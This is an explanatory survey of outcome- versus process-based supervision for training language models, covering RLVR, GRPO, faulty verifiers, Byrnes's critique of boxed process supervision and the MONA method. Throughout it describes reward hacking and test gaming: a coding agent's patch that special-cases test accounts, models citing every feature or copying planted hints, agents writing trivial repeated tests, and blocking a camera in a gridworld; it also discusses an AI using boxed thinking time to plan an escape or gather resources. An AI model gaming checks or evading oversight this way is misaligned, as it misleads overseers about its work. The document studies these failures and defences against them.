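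The result applies when the episodes already exist, the true reward function is among the candidates, and the old data cover the relevant steps. Even then, the two kinds of supervision may differ by a factor that grows as a power of $H$. Applying the result to language models is harder because the state is usually all the text so far, so each route leads to a different state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that the single-step ratio then becomes essentially the whole-episode ratio. For long traces, the guarantee could be too weak to be useful.

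In the theorem, the "outcome" is the sum of the step rewards, but a final-answer check is usually not such a sum. If each correct line earned a point, the face-mask solution would get a lower total than a clean solution of the same length, and a learner could use the difference. An answer check gives both the same score. So the theorem shows that a learner can often maximise a total without seeing its parts, but it doesn't show that checking answers will expose faulty reasoning.

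Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to agents that gather their own data. Under a similar coverage condition, learning from totals takes only about $H$ times as much data as learning from step rewards. But they also constructed a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on $d$ numbers. In these problems, an algorithm with step rewards needs at most about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, while with totals alone the number of episodes needed even for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with $d$.

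### Training reasoning models in 2026

The experiments from 2022 and 2023 relied on human labels for each step and on models that are now old. According to *PaperGym* (2026), RLVR has since become the dominant way to train models for reasoning after pretraining, and its usual form rewards only the final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of training on outcomes alone. It adds that many people believe OpenAI also used process-supervised reward models for its reasoning models, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them.

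Final-answer rewards are less useful on hard problems. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all of eight attempts about 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

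Replacing the answer check with step scores fixes the silence but creates another problem. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model to maximise the product of a reward model's step scores, its accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% under ordinary answer-based training. The reward model's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. The trained model had learned to write tidy, numbered steps that scored well and led to wrong answers. This is reward hacking of a process reward, so scoring steps does not by itself prevent it. (A model with 7 billion weights lost almost nothing on the same test.)

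VeriGate therefore uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. If some attempts succeed and others don't, it uses only the answer check. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains across six tests of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the larger one. Most of the larger model's 12% comes from a 30-problem competition, where its score rose from 6.67% to 10% because it solved one more problem. Without that test, its average gain is about 4%.

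The small model's gain is also concentrated. About two-thirds of it comes from one set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

Other researchers score both the steps and the final answer on every problem. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), programs test the parts of a solution as well as its answer. A solution with a wrong answer keeps only a quarter of the credit for its parts, and the answer has the largest weight, so any correctly formatted solution with the right answer outranks every solution with a wrong one. For example, a derivation that is correct until an arithmetic error in the last step would earn less than a muddled one that reached the right answer by luck.

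Step rewards don't reliably improve the reasoning either. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K and used a program to compare its intermediate calculations with those in the worked solutions. The model got 63.7% of answers right when rewarded only for the steps, and 53.8% when rewarded only for the answer. But on a sample of 45 questions, just 22% of the step-trained model's traces were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model. When the two rewards were mixed, with nine-tenths of the weight on steps, 60% of the traces were valid. The sample is too small to settle much, but a model can clearly match the expected calculations without reasoning soundly.

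The distinction is less clear for mathematical proofs, because a proof is the end product and also consists entirely of reasoning steps. Scoring it properly means scoring both. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that rewarding final answers was enough for leading models to master competitions that grade mainly the answer, but the same models still often wrote invalid proofs. Many theorems also have no numerical answer to check, so its developers trained a verifier to look for flaws in the proof.

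### Steps scored by results, answers scored by judgement

Knowing that a score applies to steps doesn't reveal where the score came from. Because human labels are expensive, researchers often compute step scores from final answers. In one method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model continues a partial solution many times, and the latest step gets the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This estimates $p_t$, the probability of eventual success after step $t$. (In the formula from Lightman and colleagues, $p_t$ was the probability that the line itself is correct.)

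The second line of the face-mask solution would probably get a high score under this method. It is nonsense, but it ends with 12, and almost any continuation would give 12 as the answer.

How training uses these probabilities also matters. Jia and colleagues prove that adding them up as rewards can favour the wrong policy, in one example by at least a third of the maximum possible reward. A simple case suggests why. If a solution already has a 90% chance of success, an extra line that only repeats what came before adds another 0.9 to the total. Rewarding the change in probability avoids this, because the changes add up to

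$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - p_{t-1}) = p_T - p_0$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of success before the first step, and $p_T$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The repeated line now scores zero. Each step is still scored, as in process supervision, but the total depends only on the final answer and a starting value that the solution can't affect, so the method has the same aim as a final-answer reward. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that rewarding such changes, measured for any fixed policy, leaves the best policy the same.

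Uesato and colleagues point out that people rating a step may also judge it by its result instead of examining the step itself. Lightman and colleagues' labellers could see the correct final answer while they worked. This helped them resolve their own misunderstandings, but it also meant they knew what answer each solution should reach.

The score for a final result can also come from a person's or a language model's judgment, rather than from a program or a later event. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria. A language model applies the criteria to a response, and a program then combines the results into one number. A person who gives a finished business plan a single mark before the company acts on it is also providing outcome-based supervision in the final-result sense, as is the senior engineer who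 passes or fails a finished patch. In Ought's example of the business adviser, however, supervision is process-based because someone approves the decision before its results are known.

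## Rewards from final answers that a program can check

In machine-learning papers since 2025, "outcome-based" usually describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes RLVR from two other ways of improving a language model after it has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples; in preference tuning, it learns from the judgments of another trained model; and in RLVR, it learns from the results of a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

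The aim is still to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$. But the reward is now 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is simply the probability of passing:

$$J(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y) = 1]$$

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this objective does not distinguish correct answers from wrong answers that pass the check.

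### From a group of answers to an update

Most current systems train towards this objective with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, or a close variant of it. Once the verifier has scored a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the training code subtracts the group's average from each reward to get the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

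Finally, it changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of answer $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that token's log-probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the tokens of an answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. (In practice, developers also limit how far a single update can move the policy.)

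$A_i$ has no index $t$, so every token of an answer gets the same advantage. Agrawal and colleagues note that training therefore can't separate the useful steps of a passing answer from incidental or spurious ones. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) explain in *F-GRPO* that a group gives no learning signal when all its answers pass, just as when they all fail.

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that both divisions introduce biases. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are almost always or almost never solved. Dividing by length favours short answers among those that pass and long answers among those that fail. Their variant drops both divisions, which leaves the formula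 above.

### Eight patches, one of them faulty

Suppose the payment company's coding agent writes eight patches for the missing payments, and three pass the tests. Two of the three repair the fault. The third checks for the account numbers that the tests use and handles only those accounts properly.

The average reward is 3/8, so each passing patch has an advantage of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, and each failing patch has −0.375. Training reinforces the exploit as strongly as the sound repairs. It also reinforces every token in the exploit's trace, including the line that lists the test accounts.

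The exploit's advantage depends on what else is in the group:

| Group of eight | Sound patches | Exploit | Failing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound patches and the exploit pass | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Only the exploit passes | none in the group | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| A new test catches the exploit, and two sound patches pass | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The exploit gets its strongest reinforcement when the agent can't find a real repair. Dividing by the standard deviation increases this effect, making the exploit's advantage about 1.29 in the first row and 2.65 in the second. If the exploit takes 200 tokens and a real repair takes 1,000, dividing by length also gives each token of the exploit five times the weight of each token of the repair.

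### DeepSeek-R1's choice of reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek brought this kind of training to wide attention with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one of the paper's two main models, the experimental R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. At each update, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Over 10,400 updates, the model's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

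The reward did not specify how to reason, yet the model began to write much longer traces, in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. Liu and colleagues doubt that the training caused all of this. DeepSeek's base model already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha" when they gave it maths questions. Part of the growth in length may also come from dividing by length during training, which reduces the penalty on long wrong answers.

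DeepSeek released the models' weights, and the method spread quickly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025. The reasoning training cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models might have taken some inspiration from R1. By 2026, Plyusov and colleagues were describing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a standard paradigm.

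For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek decided against neural reward models, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. But *DeepSeek-R1* also describes its own method as "outcome-based RL". The outcome-based reward models DeepSeek rejected are trained networks that predict a score for an answer, whereas its own method uses a program to check the answer, so the choice here was between learned and programmed scores rather than between outcomes and process.

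DeepSeek also gave three reasons against using step-level reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the model being trained will learn to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek did find step-level reward models good at ranking finished answers, and it cautioned that its failures don't show the approach can't work.

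Other experiments from 2025 support the worry about exploitation. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a learned process reward kept rising on validation data while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating advantages from step scores penalised answers with more steps, and the model eventually put its entire solution into a single step. Averaging over tokens instead of steps avoided this. In another failure, the model wrote answers with no steps. Adding a signal based on correct answers, such as checked rewards, fixed this.

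*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes R1's accuracy and format rewards together as "outcome-based rewards". This fits R1-Zero fairly well, although the format reward depends on the layout of the trace, not the answer. It fits the finished R1 less well. Because R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. A program can compute this reward, but it is still a reward for the trace. For general requests, DeepSeek used learned reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

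### Automatic, repeatable and correct

Calling a reward "verifiable" suggests that the check behind it is automatic, repeatable and correct, but a check can have some of these properties without the others. A check is automatic if nobody has to judge each answer, and repeatable if the same answer always gets the same result. It is correct if it passes exactly those answers that achieve what the designer wants in the world. Only correctness depends on that goal. For example, a program that accepts every software patch is automatic and repeatable, but it isn't correct because it also accepts patches that don't work.

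| | Proof checker | Maths answer key | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic? | Yes | Yes, if a program can find the answer in the text | Yes |
| Repeatable? | Yes | Yes | Usually, but tests that depend on timing can vary |
| What does a pass establish? | Every step of the formal proof follows from the rules | The final answer matches the reference | The program behaved as expected on the tested inputs |
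| What can still be wrong? | The formal statement may not express the intended theorem | The reasoning, or the reference itself | Behaviour on every other input |

A proof checker comes closest to having all three properties because it examines the whole argument, so the remaining risk is mostly in translating the problem into formal language. An answer key can't distinguish a careful deduction from a guess with invented reasoning, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A key can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, which is one reason DeepSeek made its models put the answer in a fixed place, such as a box. DeepSeek also used language models to compare short answers with a reference, which is automatic but can produce different verdicts on the same answer.

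Of these checks, test suites leave the most room for wrong answers to pass. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Shreshth Rajan, which found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of software repairs, accept an incorrect patch. Yet the paper begins by calling the verifier in mathematics and code "exact". A test suite can determine exactly whether a patch passes its tests, but the audit examined whether the patch was correct.

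Wrong rejections matter too. If a mistaken test had failed one of the two sound patches in the example, that patch would have had an advantage of −0.25, and training would have made the agent less likely to produce it.

### Training against seven damaged checks

The harm that a faulty check does is usually hard to measure, because nobody has a perfect check to compare it with. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task that has one. Rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out exactly which ones determine each decision.

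The true score depends on precision $P$, the share of cited features that really matter, and recall $Q$, how completely the explanation covers some minimal set of features that is enough to fix the decision. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

If three features determine the decision and an explanation includes those three plus five others, then $P$ is 3/8, $Q$ is 1 and the score is about 0.55.

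The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion weights for 150 steps, using either the exact score or one of seven damaged versions of it. They recorded the exact score throughout, but did not use it for training in the runs with damaged scores. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on rules left out of the training. Where the table gives two results for one setting, they come from two runs.

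| Check used as the reward | What is wrong with it | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Nothing | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Decision only | Ignores the cited features | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Random misreading of 5% of features | Noise | 0.821 |
| Random misreading of 15% of features | Noise | 0.678 and 0.648 |
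| Random misreading of 30% of features | Noise | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats some related features as the same | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Sometimes misreads what the explanation cites | 0.865 |

The sufficiency check tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing nearly every feature is an easy way to pass, and the model learned to do that. In one run, the number of features it cited rose from about five to between eight and nine. On the held-out rules, the trained model scored 0.940 on the sufficiency check in a run where its true score had fallen to 0.667.

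The decision-only check is the closest to ordinary RLVR. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested it on pairs of explanations with different true scores. It scored the worse one higher 50.4% of the time (counting a tie as half), about the same as chance. In training, it had little effect because the model already stated the right decision in almost every attempt. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the attempts in a group passed, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing. Its score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, which is within the measurement error, whereas training with the exact score raised it to 0.871 on average.

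This check classified the decision correctly, but the designer wanted good reasons, and once the decisions were right, the check could no longer help improve the reasons.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the harm in a formula:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage is how far the model's final true score falls below that of the model trained on the exact score. $s$ is the probability that the check scores the worse of two explanations higher, and $u$ is the share of training steps from which the model learns anything. For the decision-only check, $s$ is high but $u$ is only 13/150, and the formula predicts only about half of the damage in that run. $\beta$ was 1.81 for checks that score explanations too generously on average and 0.77 for checks that score them too harshly. Generous checks did more harm because they rewarded a bad habit that the model could learn, such as citing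 everything, while harsh checks mainly failed to reward good attempts.

The constants don't carry over to other set-ups. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, $\beta$ was 0.565 and 0.175. Training on sufficiency did damage in all ten repeat runs, and clearly in seven, but the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Three attempts to explain the difference failed. The evidence is therefore stronger for the pattern than for its size, and it comes from one narrow task and small models.

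In these results, the harm from reward errors depended on more than the error rate. Arunkumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which training tolerated random errors in up to 15% of outcome rewards, and other work where systematic errors sometimes made training collapse. In their own experiment, a check with a missing rule did no measurable harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking within a group.

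### When more answers pass and fewer are correct

Moya and colleagues approach the problem mathematically. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer passes, and $q$ the share of passing answers that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the probability of a correct answer is $p(1-q)$. Its rate of change during training is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

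The first term is the gain from more answers passing, and the second is the loss from more of the passing answers being wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls when $p$ increases and the loss exceeds the gain. In the example with eight patches, $p$ is 3/8 and $q$ is 1/3, so a quarter of all patches are sound. If later in training six of eight patches pass and five of those are exploits, the average reward doubles from 0.375 to 0.75 and the share of sound patches halves to an eighth.

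Whether this happens can't be read off the advantages, which are the same for sound patches and exploits. It also depends on how an update that reinforces one kind of answer affects the others. Write $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the directions in which the weights must move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that, under idealised training with perfectly smooth updates, the share of accepted errors grows exactly when

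$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and with the directions held fixed it grows with $q$, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can be positive or negative. It would be positive if the changes that help the agent write sound repairs instead of failing patches also favoured the exploit over the sound repairs. If the first term is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks even though the verifier keeps accepting them.

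In a small simulation, the results depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness both rose. With 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell. With 50%, it fell throughout. An imperfect check can therefore still improve a model, but an early improvement may not last.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the company couldn't discover the problem from the training record alone, even if it saved every prompt, answer, verdict and weight. Suppose all accepted answers are correct in one world and some are wrong in another. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds the same way and leaves the same record. The proof allows any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong. It deliberately excludes knowledge of what the service is for, which an engineer uses when reading the exploit and noticing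 the list of test accounts.

The proposed remedy uses audits to check whether accepted answers are really correct. The training code adds a correction that makes the errors found in audits less likely. The code also removes any part of the correction that would change how fast the overall pass rate grows, so any probability the accepted errors lose goes to correct answers.

To test this, the researchers had a language model with half a billion weights replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a copied hint always passed despite being wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject.

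| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 2.2% |
| GRPO with correction | A quarter, on average | 95.2% |
| GRPO with correction | All | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but almost none were correct, even though the model could learn to do the task properly. The researchers planted the shortcut in every prompt and taught the model to use it, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

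Like the decision-only check, this check covered only the outcome, but its fault was that it covered too little of the answer. A program that compared every digit would have rejected the errors this one accepted, without checking any reasoning. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a better check of the decision would not have helped, because what the designer wanted was in the explanation.

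For the payment service, an audit could mean that an engineer reads a quarter of the patches that pass the tests. The result from the digit task may not carry over directly. The planted shortcut in that task was the same in every prompt, so making some audited errors less likely would also make the others less likely. But patches can be wrong in many unrelated ways, and an engineer who reads a patch before the company installs it can miss the same fault that the tests missed.

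## Feedback from what happens after an action is carried out

Loss reward is outcome-based in the real-consequence sense because it counts the missing payments a month after the company installs a patch. In the alternative, foresight approval, an overseer judges how good an action looks without seeing its effects, as the engineer does in edit review.

Real results can expose a fault that everyone who reviewed a patch missed. But training on results reinforces whatever improved them. If the patch lowered the count of missing payments by delaying the ledger entries that the accountants compare, training would reinforce the delay, even if no one noticed it.

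What happens after an action is carried out hardly matters for a single maths answer. The model writes "12", a program compares it with the answer key, and nothing else happens. A line of working can influence later lines, but it can't change the key. A coding agent that works for a day edits files, runs programs and perhaps sends messages, so its later scores depend on an environment that its earlier actions have changed, perhaps by rewriting the tests.

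### The proposal that Byrnes misread

Holden Karnofsky recommended "process-based supervision" in an essay on aligning very powerful AI if it arrived soon, and cited Ought. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, assumed that Karnofsky wanted to limit how much opaque computation a system does between readable steps. That may be a fair reading of Ought, whose definition requires parts that people can understand, but Karnofsky meant something else. Byrnes recalls in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that finding this out took many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread.

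Byrnes uses the example of an AI that is asked to design cheaper lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, for cars. The AI thinks, prints out its proposed next step, carries it out, and thinks again. Now and then people pick a printout and score it. Each printout is the end product of thinking that nobody can read, so scoring it doesn't show people how the AI works. Byrnes therefore objected that the name "process-based" blurred the line between "a plan and a hope". The plan is to score the printouts, in the hope that they describe everything important the AI is doing, which the scoring can't guarantee. An AI could use its thinking time to work out how to escape onto the internet, then print whatever helped it do so.

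Karnofsky's version doesn't require readable thinking. The AI may brainstorm for five hours in a form that no one can follow and then propose an email, as long as it had no contact with people or the live internet during those hours. Byrnes reconstructs the procedure roughly like this:

1. The AI thinks in a closed environment, or "box". It may use a scratchpad and a saved copy of the internet, but it can't send anything out.
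2. It proposes a step that it can't carry out inside the box, such as sending an email.
3. In a small share of cases, auditors judge how reasonable the proposal looks before anyone acts on it.
4. Training uses that judgement to adjust only what the AI did since its previous proposal, and treats everything earlier as fixed.
5. A person or a simple program carries out the proposal, and the AI starts thinking again.

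Suppose one of the AI's emails wins it a larger computing budget, and its next proposal is better as a result. The fourth rule prevents a high score for that proposal from reinforcing the email. Byrnes agrees that this solves a real problem. Without the rule, an AI might gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, do better at its task, and have the habit of gaining such resources reinforced until people could no longer control the AI.

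The auditors can still reward proposals that look better than they are, so the AI may learn to mislead them. Byrnes accepts Karnofsky's argument that this is much less dangerous than learning to gain power in the outside world.

### Planning in the box and working for an auditor

Byrnes is more worried about what the AI learns during its hours of thinking. A long brainstorm produces better proposals if the AI sets itself subgoals, plans ahead, invents its own methods and predicts how the auditors will react, so training would encourage these skills. If the AI cared about what happened after the episode, Byrnes sees nothing that would naturally stop it from using them to make one proposal the first step in a longer scheme. Whether training would give it such a goal is a separate question. Less thinking time would reduce the danger but also make the AI less useful.

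Even if the AI never schemes, it may not get much done. Byrnes compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end as soon as it is sent and that the boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. This employee cares about a reply only to the extent that the boss would have predicted one, whereas even a lazy and selfish human employee still cares about next week's meeting.

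The project then advances only as far as the auditor can see ahead. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. The question might be excellent, but an auditor who hasn't followed the whole design can't distinguish it from a thousand similar ones. Or suppose the AI proposes buying a laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure, and the AI has learned to write whatever scores well. Byrnes suspects that a very advanced AI could achieve nothing significant under this kind of training.

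Byrnes expects future AI to learn somewhat as a human brain does, and warns that the argument may not apply to language models. Rohin Shah, who helped to turn the idea into a training method called MONA, is more optimistic in the comments on a 2025 post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah. Someone overseeing an agent that books restaurant tables might carelessly approve a click on the menu. After seeing where the agent ended up, they would approve going back and probably wouldn't make the same mistake again. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Byrnes and Shah could both be right, because a restaurant booking is far easier to oversee than an aeroplane design.

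### From the ordinary objective to MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) formalized the idea mathematically and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself.

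In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action

$$\arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big)$$

The first term is the reward for this action. The sum adds the rewards for all later actions until the episode ends at step $T$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. Myopic training drops the sum:

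$$\arg\max_a \; r(s_i,a)$$

This gives the agent no reason to prepare for later steps, whether in good ways or bad ones. MONA restores some foresight by adding the overseer's judgement:

$$\arg\max_a \; \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the reward for what the action achieves immediately, and $r^A$ is foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This estimate must not depend on what actually happens next.

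Suppose the payment company's agent writes tests and then a patch, and the patch's score is the share of those tests it passes. A reviewer scores the tests before the agent starts the patch. The numbers in this example are invented.

| First step | Reviewer's score for the tests | Expected score for the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| One easy test, repeated | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

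Ordinary training favours the easy test, which scores 1.7 against 1.4 for the thorough tests. When MONA adjusts the first step, it compares only 0.9 for the thorough tests with 0.7 for the easy test, so it favours the thorough tests. The reviewer doesn't need to recognise the trick, as long as they think the thorough tests are slightly better.

Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about incentives in Theorem 3.1. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. When choosing action $a_i$, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step $i$ to the end of the episode, while a MONA agent has one only over $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

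The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A control incentive over something exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that the agent is trying to maximise. (In this diagram, $s_i$ includes the immediate effect of $a_i$.) For an ordinary agent, there is such a path to the reward at every later step $j$:

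$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

For a MONA agent, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count when it chooses $a_i$, and the paths to them don't go through any later state.

The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem covers only what the objective rewards, and a trained network may behave in ways the objective does not reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could stumble into a multi-step hack whose first step happened to look good.

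### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the code. Another copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The code's score was the fraction of the first copy's tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

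Gemini could already solve problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500, and ran each method ten times. Both methods used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary training let the code score also reinforce the way the agent had written its tests.

At first, both agents' code improved. After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training was typically repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so its code passed all ten tests by returning the list unchanged. That code was also eight characters shorter than code that called Python's sorting function, which saved 0.016 in penalties. Later, the agent's code returned a fixed value.

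This agent scored better than the MONA agent on its own tests but worse on tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent kept improving, and on the sorting problem it simply sorted the list.

The agent that cheated had received a score for each step, so step scoring does not by itself prevent multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues explain that if later rewards still count towards earlier steps, the agent learns from step scores to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward. Shah describes scoring each step and stopping later rewards from counting towards earlier steps as largely separate choices.

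David Lindner, another of the researchers, told Daniel Filan in a 2025 podcast interview that some people had once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does. By 2025 the term usually meant rewarding individual steps while still optimising for their sum. Lindner guessed that the meaning of "MONA" would also drift, in perhaps two years.

Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they were correct. Lindner replied that nothing in the training pushed it towards them, and that the scoring model probably gave more comprehensive tests somewhat higher scores despite its instructions. The team hadn't tried a scorer that assessed only correctness. In the payment example, if a reviewer gave both sets of tests 0.9, MONA's training would favour neither, and the result would depend on the agent's existing habits. The experiment therefore supports MONA when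 the overseer at least slightly favours varied tests over ten identical ones.

### A box in front of the camera

The researchers used a game on a four-by-four grid to study longer sequences of actions. An agent can push two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 steps otherwise. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first.

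Suppose the honest plan takes 6 steps and the camera-blocking plan takes 18. The intended return in the table subtracts 1 for a second box instead of adding 1.

| Plan | Return the agent receives | Return the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 |
| Block the camera, push in both | 2 − 0.18 = 1.82 | 1 − 1 − 0.18 = −0.18 |

The reward for the second box equals the total penalty for 100 steps. Because an episode can't last longer than 50 steps, any camera-blocking plan that the agent can finish earns more total reward than the plan that leaves the camera unblocked.

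Farquhar and colleagues computed an ideal policy that pushes in exactly one box, then approved of each move according to how well that policy could do afterwards. With the path lengths above, a move along the honest route keeps the expected total at 0.94. If a move towards blocking the camera makes the ideal policy's route two steps longer, the expected total falls to 0.92. The ideal policy would never collect the second box, so a move gets no extra approval for making it possible to collect that box. The MONA agent takes the honest route even though no rule forbids blocking the camera.

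Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original team's released data on neural-network agents:

| Training | Blocked the camera and pushed in extra boxes | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the MONA agents avoided the hack only because they had never come across it. They started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch.

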